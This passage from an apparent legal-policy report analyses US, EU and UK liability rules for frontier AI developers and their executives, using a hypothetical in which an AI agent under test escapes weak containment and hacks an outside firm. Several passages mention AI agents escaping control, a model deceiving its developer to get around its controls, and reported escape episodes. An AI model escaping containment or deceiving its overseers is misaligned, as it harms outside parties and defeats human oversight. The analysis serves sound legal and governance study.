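The law's strongest provision requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the developer writes the promise and has a reason to keep it vague. The law lists ten topics the framework must address but sets no level of safety for any of them. According to its opening findings, safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the law imposes no duty to take such care. A claimant could cite that finding in court but could not sue for breach of it.

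The reporting duty is also narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents on the list involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, so a $40 million break-in does not qualify because of the size of the loss alone. The closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face attack. California also exempts incident reports from its public-records law, so even if a developer did report an intrusion, the state might know who was responsible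 while the victim did not.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. It would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law, which takes effect in January 2027, dropped the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended act, SB 53 and Illinois' SB 315 as versions of one template.

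Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the law goes further than the other two by requiring an independent audit every year. The engrossed bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report.

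However, the auditor mainly decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which largely means whether it has followed its own framework. In the worked case, an auditor could criticise the developer's internal controls, but the bill does not require the auditor to assess whether refusing the precaution was reasonable. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that audits begin in 2028, a year after the law takes effect.

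### The European Union's AI Act

The EU comes closer to a duty of care. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A provider that recorded a risk but did nothing about it would struggle to show that it had mitigated that risk. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026 and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

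The Act has two limits that matter in the worked case. It generally exempts research and testing on a model before anyone places it on the market, so an unreleased agent under test may fall outside it. It also doesn't require the provider to compensate anyone.

| Law | Main threshold | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
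| New York RAISE Act | Same template | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | As in New York, plus an annual audit | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Test models, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

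None of the three state laws gives an injured outsider a new right to sue. Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary for government buyers, says this explicitly about the Illinois law. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* mentions private suits under the California law only for whistleblowers.

### How California gave up a duty of care

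In 2024, California nearly enacted a stronger law, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even the early text in California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) relied on the attorney general, rather than victims, to enforce the law and collect penalties. But a breach of the statutory duty could have been strong evidence in a victim's negligence suit.

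Legislators weakened the bill in August 2024 after AI companies objected. They removed the proposed regulator and largely prevented the attorney general from seeking penalties until harm had happened or was imminent. For violations causing serious harm, the final text still allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

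In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which replaced the duty of care with disclosure requirements. Legislators then weakened that bill too. Amendments listed by a California State Assembly committee lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and narrowed the definition of some incidents to those that cause actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

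### What the penalties are worth

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just qualifies as large. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, it is less than half an hour's revenue, whereas the EU could fine that developer up to $600 million. American prosecutors can allege many violations at once, but they would need 600 at California's maximum to match the EU maximum.

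Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) lists only failures by large frontier developers as grounds for a penalty. A well-funded laboratory that trains a frontier model before earning much revenue has reporting duties in California but therefore appears to face no civil penalty for neglecting them.

In the worked case, the chief executive's refusal would violate SB 53 only if the company's framework had promised the precaution. Even then, one penalty could at most equal the $1 million the company saved by refusing. If an intrusion happens in one test out of ten, and the attorney general discovers such violations only after an intrusion, the expected penalty is at most $100,000, well below the amount saved.

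The compliance officer's report may be a separate violation. SB 53 forbids a large developer from making a materially false statement about following its framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable. If the report reached the state or the public, the company would have to explain why it was reasonable to claim that all controls were in place after its chief executive had refused one. The maximum penalty is again $1 million.

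The size of these penalties matters much more if the legislature removes the developer's liability for damages, because a developer that expects to pay a $40 million judgment already has a much stronger incentive than the penalty.

### The Illinois shield

A liability shield bars or limits claims, usually on condition that the company meets stated requirements. Illinois considered one, SB 3444, in 2026. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, developers would not have been responsible for the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or for $1 billion or more of property damage, if they had published detailed safety and transparency plans and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The Illinois General Assembly's text of the bill also gave developers other ways to comply, such as agreeing to be bound by the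 safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice.

The shield would mainly have barred negligence claims over the largest losses. A developer that carelessly let an agent destroy $40 million of property would have had to pay, but it could have owed nothing if the same carelessness had destroyed $4 billion. This reverses the usual reasoning that activities capable of greater harm should face stricter rules.

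It would also have given developers another reason not to look for risks. Recklessness generally means consciously disregarding a serious risk, so in a billion-dollar version of the worked case, the safety officer's written request might defeat the shield. A developer whose staff had never looked for the problem would have a better chance of keeping the shield.

OpenAI supported the bill. In a statement to CBS News, it defended transparency rules and a consistent framework across states, with penalties like those in California and New York, but did not explain why developers should be immune from negligence claims. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This was an exaggeration, because the bill would still have allowed claims for smaller losses and for reckless conduct, but the objection is fair for catastrophes. Anthropic instead supported SB 3261,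 which required independent audits and incident reports.

Both bills needed a vote in the full state Senate by 15 May. In July, Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, which includes the audits that Anthropic wanted.

### Exchanging compliance for protection

The case for a liability shield is stronger than SB 3444 suggests. Under negligence law, a developer learns only after an accident whether a jury thinks it should have spent more on precautions. If it could get its precautions approved beforehand, it would know how much to spend, and it could follow one standard instead of guessing what juries in 50 states will require.

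Certification might also produce better standards. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to certify developers who choose to join. A certified developer would have to meet a "heightened standard of care", and in return it could not be sued in tort over its customers' misuse of its models. Other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, would still apply.

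Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. Developers change their models almost weekly, so he would have the private bodies examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Several bodies could try different methods and compete on cost and technical standards. They could also pass safety information between developers, who might violate competition law if they shared it directly.

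The protection would help a developer whose customer used a model to write a computer worm, but not the developer in the worked case, which was running its own agent. This limit is sensible because a developer controls its own tests much better than it controls millions of customers. The harder case is a developer that hosts a model and ignores clear signs that a customer is using it for an attack. Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards a governance system might encourage, so a certifying body could make it a condition of certification.

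The main objection to any such exchange is that developers would do no more than a low standard requires. Suppose a law shielded developers from claims over their own agents too, and the certifying body didn't require the $1 million precaution. A certified developer would save $1 million by leaving it out, and outsiders would bear an extra $3.6 million in expected losses. If the body did require the precaution, the developer would buy it, as it would under a negligence rule if it expected the jury to judge care correctly.

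A shield of this kind therefore replaces the jury's judgment with the certifying body's. The body has more expertise and can look at a test before anything goes wrong, but it may have worse incentives. If developers can choose which certifying body to pay, a body that demands expensive precautions will lose customers. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could shop around for the best rating on their mortgage securities. Ball proposes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, the most important of which would be government oversight of the bodies. That oversight would bring back some of the need for an expert regulator that private governance is supposed to avoid.

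A liability shield also reduces what the public learns from accidents. If a judge dismisses a claim because the developer holds a certificate, the judge may never order the developer to hand over its test results and internal messages.

California's SB 813 applied a similar idea. As introduced in 2025 by State Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill would have let the attorney general approve private regulatory organisations. Certification by one of them would have helped a developer defend itself against claims for personal injury or property damage.

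A weaker protection seems better than full immunity. The law could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care and let a claimant rebut the presumption with specific evidence. This would give a careful developer most of the certainty it wants. In the worked case, the outside firm could still win by producing the safety officer's request and the chief executive's refusal.

### When the company itself commits a crime

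A company can treat damages and civil penalties as a cost of doing business. A criminal conviction also condemns the company publicly, and the company may lose government contracts. Slabe adds that a court can put a convicted company on probation and order it to run a supervised compliance programme, and that a conviction could support an order to withdraw a model.

A company has no mind of its own, so the law has to attribute a person's state of mind to it. Under the American federal rule, a company is guilty if an employee, even a junior one, commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. England's rule is narrower, although Parliament has recently widened it, and requires that a senior manager commit the crime while acting within his or her authority.

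Both rules require a human being with a guilty mind. An AI system is neither a person nor an employee, so its conduct cannot make its developer guilty under either rule. The office of Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is investigating whether ChatGPT helped a man accused of a campus shooting. Uthmeier told reporters that a person who had given the same answers would face a murder charge.

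The hacking offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, require someone to have knowingly or intentionally entered a computer or sent code to it. In the worked case, the chief executive accepted a 10% risk that the agent would break into someone's systems, but did not intend it to. No employee committed the offence, so there is no crime to attribute to the company.

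The compliance officer's report could be more dangerous for the company. If he knew it was false and sent it to a federal agency, he may have committed a crime, and the company would be guilty too if he acted partly for its benefit. If he did not know it was false, prosecutors might try to combine his statement with the chief executive's knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. Courts have been much more reluctant to use this approach to find that a company intended to deceive when no single employee did.

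One of two proposals to close the gap for AI agents comes from the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis. As Slabe describes it, the law would treat an AI system's conduct as the company's own if the company controls the system and benefits from it. Courts would infer the guilty mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Slabe doubts that prosecutors could easily prove such a pattern, and objects that the quality of a company's safeguards would not affect its guilt.

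He prefers a new offence based on a British law of 2023, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. For AI, prosecutors would have to prove that a system the company had developed and deployed caused harm above a set threshold. The company would avoid conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions. Internal use would count as deployment, so the offence could apply to the worked case if the threshold were $40 million or less. The developer would then have to justify refusing a $1 million precaution its safety officer had requested.

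Placing this burden on the company is reasonable because the company has the evidence, but it is also the riskiest part of the proposal. After a serious accident, almost any precaution the company left out may look essential to a jury, so even a careful developer might plead guilty to avoid a trial. Slabe replies that convictions would be rare and that the purpose is to change how companies behave.

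### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy had introduced a narrower bill by 1 October 2026, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The bill would make two main changes, according to the news site MeriTalk. First, provisions of the hacking law would apply to an operator that knowingly runs an AI agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. Second, a developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also seek injunctions. Murphy says executives could also face prison.

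The developer in the worked case is also the operator, so both changes would apply to it. It knowingly ran the agent. Whose recklessness counts is unclear from the bill's summary, but an agent cannot be reckless in the legal sense, so a court would presumably ask whether the company was. The chief executive's refusal after a written warning is good evidence that it was. Under the rule for developers, prosecutors would have to show that the company at least had reason to know what the agent could do, which would be easy if the company was testing the agent's hacking skills.

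The words "had reason to know" come close to an ordinary negligence standard, which is normal in a civil claim but unusual for a serious crime. Slabe points out that the Supreme Court presumes a fault requirement where penalties and stigma are severe. Courts might therefore read the criminal provision narrowly.

The bill could matter more to the outside firm as a source of compensation. The hacking law already lets victims sue, and its definition of loss includes the cost of responding to an intrusion and restoring data, as well as revenue lost because a service was interrupted. Negligence law tends to exclude these financial losses. If the bill uses the same definition, the firm could recover its investigation costs and at least some of its $30 million in lost sales. However, the existing law forbids suits over the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. Congress would have to make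 clear that this exclusion doesn't protect a developer that failed to install safeguards.

### Proposals in Congress at the end of 2026

In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Republican Senator Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a federal duty of care. Developers of the most capable models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. The negotiators were also discussing a power to block unsafe releases, and companies could challenge a block in court.

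This would be a stronger duty than any of the three states imposes. But Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable, and the reports don't cover whether victims could sue for a breach. The worked case might fall outside the duty, since a $40 million loss is not a catastrophe. The same weak controls might still expose others to a catastrophe, though.

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan introduced in July, is mainly about reporting and audits. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that it would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk".

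Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to regular outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but it could be slow when an agent has already escaped.

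Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released an AI safety framework in October that emphasizes federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). According to Crowell & Moring, the framework would also require developers to report any material loss of control over an autonomous agent. This requirement would cover the worked case, which SB 53's definition probably does not cover.

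### Whether federal law should displace state law

The proposals differ most over pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but the administration can also put pressure on state legislatures. A Utah bill similar to SB 53 died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable".

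Technology companies want one national standard. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade association for the industry, argues that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small companies. His argument is weaker when applied to frontier safety laws, since the three state laws share a template and reserve their heaviest duties for developers earning more than $500 million. Others worry that Congress will displace state laws and then fail to keep its own up to date. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, criticised a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith (2026) reports the debate in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

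Pre-emption can also shield companies from liability, even when it isn't called a liability shield. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a catheter burst in his artery. The Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of the device barred his claims, because a verdict under state law would have imposed a requirement that the federal regulator had not. A clause preserving state lawsuits may not prevent pre-emption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the federal safety statute preserved common-law liability, but the Court still barred a suit over a car without an airbag because the suit conflicted with a federal rule that let manufacturers choose among safety devices.

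As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Act preserves generally applicable law, which should include negligence. The outside firm's claim in the worked case would probably survive, because it concerns a missing precaution. A developer could more plausibly argue that a failure-to-warn claim imposes a new obligation about risk transparency. Congress could avoid this argument by stating that compliance with the Act is no defence to a tort claim.

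On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would turn the clause into "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes as of 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A floor would suit states that want to add a duty of care or a right to compensation, but companies would still have to follow different rules in different states.

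AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that, as of 4 December, lawmakers had not settled pre-emption or the core of a federal bill. From January 2027, Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, if every Democrat voted in favour and every member took part. Trump has said that existing powers are sufficient, so a federal duty of care is unlikely to become law soon unless he changes his mind. States may act first. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah's coming session, and Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November.

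## Personal liability of executives, directors and employees

The state laws for frontier developers penalize the company. In the worked case, the chief executive could refuse the precaution and the developer could pay a $1 million penalty, but he would lose nothing himself unless the board cut his pay or dismissed him. There are four main legal routes for holding an individual liable when a company does wrong.

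| What makes the individual liable | State of mind required | Who brings the case | Who receives any money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part in the wrong | Whatever the wrong itself requires, so carelessness is enough for negligence | The injured party | The injured party |
| Failing to prevent an offence he had the power to prevent | None | Prosecutors | The state |
| Failing to oversee the company | Bad faith | Usually a shareholder, on the company's behalf | The company |
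| Neglecting an area for which he is the named person | Carelessness | A regulator | The state |

### Taking part in the wrong

California's leading case on directors' personal liability is *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). A woman had installed extra lights outside her Los Angeles home after a burglary, and the directors of her residents' association ordered her to disconnect them. After she complied, an intruder raped and robbed her. The state's highest court let her sue the directors personally for negligence. It said directors are liable if they authorised, directed or took part in the wrongful conduct, or if they knew or should have known of a hazard under their control and carelessly failed to deal with it.

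The chief executive in the worked case seems to meet both tests, because he read the warning, controlled the money and made the decision. The outside firm would still have to prove every element of negligence against him, and the rule against recovering purely financial losses would protect him as much as it protects the developer. An engineer who started the test knowing the precaution was missing also took part, although a jury might find that she reasonably relied on her superiors.

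English law is more lenient toward directors whose company is liable without fault. In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), a trade-mark case, the UK Supreme Court said that directors who cause their company to commit such a wrong are jointly liable only if they knew the facts that made the act wrongful. Under this rule, if a legislature made AI developers strictly liable, their directors would not automatically share that liability.

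The outside firm usually gains little by suing the chief executive as well as the developer, since a frontier developer can pay $40 million more easily than he can. His personal liability matters if the developer is bankrupt or has a liability shield that doesn't cover him.

### Failing to prevent an offence

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, courts can convict a manager who neither took part in an offence nor knew about it. Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. A jury convicted him over illegal shipments but could not agree about the company. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1943, saying that federal food and drug law put the burden on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

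The US Supreme Court case *United States v. Park* (1975) shows how this works in a large company. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. Its inspectors found similar conditions in Baltimore in late 1971, and in March 1972 they still found contaminated food there. Park had delegated sanitation to people he considered dependable, and testified that he could have done nothing more constructive than they were already doing. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

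The Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation, or to correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. If an officer produces some evidence that he was powerless to do so, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. Prosecutors could use the Philadelphia letter against Park because it showed that he already knew his system of delegation might fail.

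Three justices dissented. They accepted that an officer could be guilty for failing to take care, but objected that the trial judge had told the jury to convict if Park was "responsible" without explaining what that meant.

Later defendants have faced harsher penalties than a $250 fine. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for a father and son whose eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak. Prosecutors had not shown that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

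The doctrine would fit the worked case if there were a suitable offence to apply it to. The chief executive could have prevented the intrusion for $1 million, and he would be guilty even if he had never opened the safety officer's request, provided he had the authority to act. Earlier escapes would count against him much as the Philadelphia letter counted against Park, and the 80 episodes that California alleges at OpenAI could be used the same way. But the doctrine removes the need to prove knowledge only when the underlying offence doesn't require it. The federal hacking law requires someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and the three state safety laws impose civil penalties on companies.

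Congress could create a suitable offence, though probably not one with long prison sentences. Slabe notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties. Legislatures that want longer sentences usually require proof of fault. For example, the Australian workplace manslaughter laws that Slabe worked on allow a company's officers to be imprisoned for up to 25 years, but only where negligence causes a death at work.

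### Failing to oversee the company

Directors owe duties to their company, and if they breach them, a shareholder can sue on the company's behalf. OpenAI Group and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's courts set the main rules.

*In re Caremark* (1996) concerned a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors for referring patients. The judge, William Allen, said that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's highest court said that directors breach this duty if they fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Either breach requires bad faith, so even gross carelessness is not enough.

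Shareholders rarely win suits against directors for failures of oversight, but a board that ignores its company's most obvious danger is vulnerable. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular procedure for discussing it. If the directors of a frontier AI developer never received reports on containment failures, they would be in a similar position.

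A 2023 decision about McDonald's confirmed that officers have the duty too. Shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge, Travis Laster, ruled that officers must watch for problems in their own area and report serious ones upwards. A chief executive's area is the whole company. Liability again requires bad faith. Laster dismissed the claims against the company's directors in March 2023.

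Delaware courts distinguish between failing to stop a company from breaking the law and failing to manage a business risk. In 2022 a judge dismissed a suit against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. The judge found that weak oversight of cybersecurity did not amount to bad faith, and that the shareholders had not shown that the directors knowingly let the company break the law. California's SB 53 could make such suits easier to bring against a frontier developer's board, because it requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Directors who ignore reports that their company is not doing so are ignoring a breach of the law.

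In the worked case, the chief executive received a clear warning about the whole company's exposure. If he thought the risk was small and the money better spent elsewhere, a Delaware court would probably treat his refusal to pay for the precaution as a bad business decision and not punish it. His position would be much worse if he knew the developer's framework had promised the precaution, because Delaware law treats knowingly causing a company to break the law as disloyal. Even then, the damages would go to the developer, not the outside firm.

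### Responsibility for a named area

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had sheltered behind an "accountability firewall". They could say that they had not known about a problem, or that a committee had made the decision. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most of the financial sector. It works in five steps:

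1. The firm chooses a person for each senior role, and a regulator must approve the appointment.
2. The firm gives the regulator a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the areas for which that person is accountable.
3. The manager must take reasonable steps to ensure that those areas comply with the regulator's rules. Norton Rose Fulbright identifies this duty as Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2.
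4. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator has to show that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that job could reasonably have taken. Parliament dropped an earlier plan to make managers prove that they had.
5. The regulator can fine the manager, publish a criticism, restrict the manager's work or ban him or her from the industry.

One example is the case of Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes the bank's move to a new computer system in April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but online, telephone and mobile banking broke down almost immediately. All 550 branches had problems, and some of the trouble lasted for months.

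Abarca's statement of responsibilities covered information technology, including the design and management of the move. He was also responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS, a sister company that was building the new system. On 5 April SABIS sent a letter expressing confidence that the system was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and parts of the letter described work that SABIS and its suppliers still expected to do. Abarca told colleagues deciding whether to go ahead that they could rely on SABIS's confirmation. He had not checked whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' assurances critically, and nobody put the letter in the board's papers.

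The regulator found that he had relied too heavily on the letter and had not made sure that SABIS was formally reassessed after earlier problems. It judged his conduct "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his job. It did not accuse him of dishonesty, and it acknowledged that he had helped to postpone the move in 2017 and had believed that it would not happen until the system was ready. It fined him £116,600, reduced by 30% to £81,620 because he settled early.

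TSB itself had paid two regulators £48.65 million the previous December, according to a Bank of England news release. That is almost 600 times Abarca's fine. His fine came five years after the disruption, a long time in an industry that changes as quickly as AI.

The regime does not cover AI developers. If a similar one did, the chief executive in the worked case would probably be the named person for decisions that the safety officer could not make alone. A regulator would ask what he knew, what the precaution cost and what else he had done to contain the agent. He would find it difficult to show that he took reasonable steps if he had refused to spend $1 million to avoid $3.6 million of expected harm. Unlike a shareholder, the regulator wouldn't need to show bad faith. It could also act before the agent had hurt anyone if the missing precaution already broke a rule.

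Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* points out that the findings concerned Abarca's own assurance to the board. It was less clear whether a manager would also be liable for subordinates' misconduct.

### Signing reports and answering the regulator

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to sign its financial reports. They certify that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 20 if the act was wilful.

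The signature is useful evidence, but prosecutors still have to prove knowledge. That was difficult in their first major case, against Richard Scrushy, head of the hospital company HealthSouth. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former chief financial officers testified against him. A separate provision requires the same two officers to repay bonuses if the company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct. Federal courts have applied it to executives who had done nothing wrong themselves.

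In the worked case, only the compliance officer signed the report. A law modelled on Sarbanes-Oxley would require the chief executive to certify the developer's controls as well. He could hardly deny knowing about a missing control that he had refused to pay for, so he would have to disclose it or risk prosecution. Disclosing it truthfully in the certificate would protect him, but it would not remove the danger.

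Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 punishes managers mainly for obstructing the regulator, Ofcom. When Ofcom demands information from an online service, it can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company then commits an offence, for example by giving false information, the named manager is also guilty unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

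The Act goes further on child safety. A company commits an offence if, without a reasonable excuse, it fails to comply with an Ofcom order to correct certain failures to protect children. Its senior officers are also guilty if they consented to the offence, deliberately ignored it or caused it by neglect. An AI law on this model would punish the chief executive in the worked case only if a regulator had ordered the precaution before he refused it. That gives executives fair notice, but it works only if the regulator finds the problem before the agent escapes.

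### AI lawsuits and bills that reach individuals

Claimants in the AI cases have relied mainly on the first route. The Raines sued Sam Altman as well as OpenAI over their son's death, and allege that Altman hurried the model's release by bypassing safety procedures. If they prove that he did this himself, his position would be like that of the directors in *Frances T*. Garcia sued both founders of Character Technologies, but the parties settled before a court decided whether either founder was liable.

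Several members of Congress want criminal penalties. MeriTalk reports that Senator Murphy said his AI Agent Accountability Act would force "the heads of big AI companies" to develop responsibly or face prison. The bill's announced terms do not clearly support that claim, because they make "operators" and "developers" liable, and these are normally companies. To imprison the chief executive in the worked case, prosecutors would have to show that those words cover the executive personally, or that the executive took part in the company's offence. Hawley and Murphy could settle this by stating which officers are liable and whether an officer must have known of the danger.

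Representative Ro Khanna of California has focused more directly on employees. In September he demanded that creators of AI that does illegal things "either face liability or criminal sanction" (Los Angeles Times, *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*, 2026). Two weeks later he announced the Human Control Over AI Act. According to a CNBC report relayed by Stan (*'Civilizational extinction risk'*, 2026), the bill would create criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. A new federal agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models. The bill would also make it a crime against humanity to deploy a model that destroys civilian populations, and require developers to carry extensive liability insurance before releasing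 models. When Crowell & Moring described the bill on 18 November, Khanna was still planning to introduce it.

As reported, the bill might not cover the chief executive in the worked case, because he refused to add a safeguard rather than disabling one. He would be guilty of knowingly deploying an unauthorised system only if the test counted as deployment and the developer lacked a licence for it. The engineers who run such tests are more exposed. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* quotes CNBC's wording, in which "knowingly" applies to deployment but not to disabling a safeguard. Testers often have good reason to disable safeguards, because they want to know what a model can do without them. The bill should exempt approved tests and require proof that an employee knew they were creating a danger. Otherwise, a junior engineer could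 go to prison even if the executive who refused to pay for containment faced no penalty.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had established rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, individuals who recklessly breached certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a 10-year ban from the industry. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the prison sentences would apply to "certain company decisionmakers" as well as to people outside companies. The offence would be building or deploying a forbidden system, however safely, so any liability for an executive who carelessly tested a permitted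 system would have to come from another law.

### The argument from incentives

Tsetis (2026) argues for personal liability from a businessman's perspective in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*. He co-founded the hair-growth supplement company Nutrafol and invests in Anthropic and xAI. In his view, companies treat fines as an expense, and AI executives can make billions from risky decisions without risking anything of their own. He also contends that people who are personally answerable pay more attention, because they worry about dangers that are not on the safety checklist and make sure bad news reaches them early.

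He would punish only executives who knew of serious risks and released a system anyway, underfunded their safety teams, ignored warnings or hid problems. This is much narrower than the rule in his old industry, supplements, where executives can be convicted without knowing of the violation, under the same doctrine used to convict Park.

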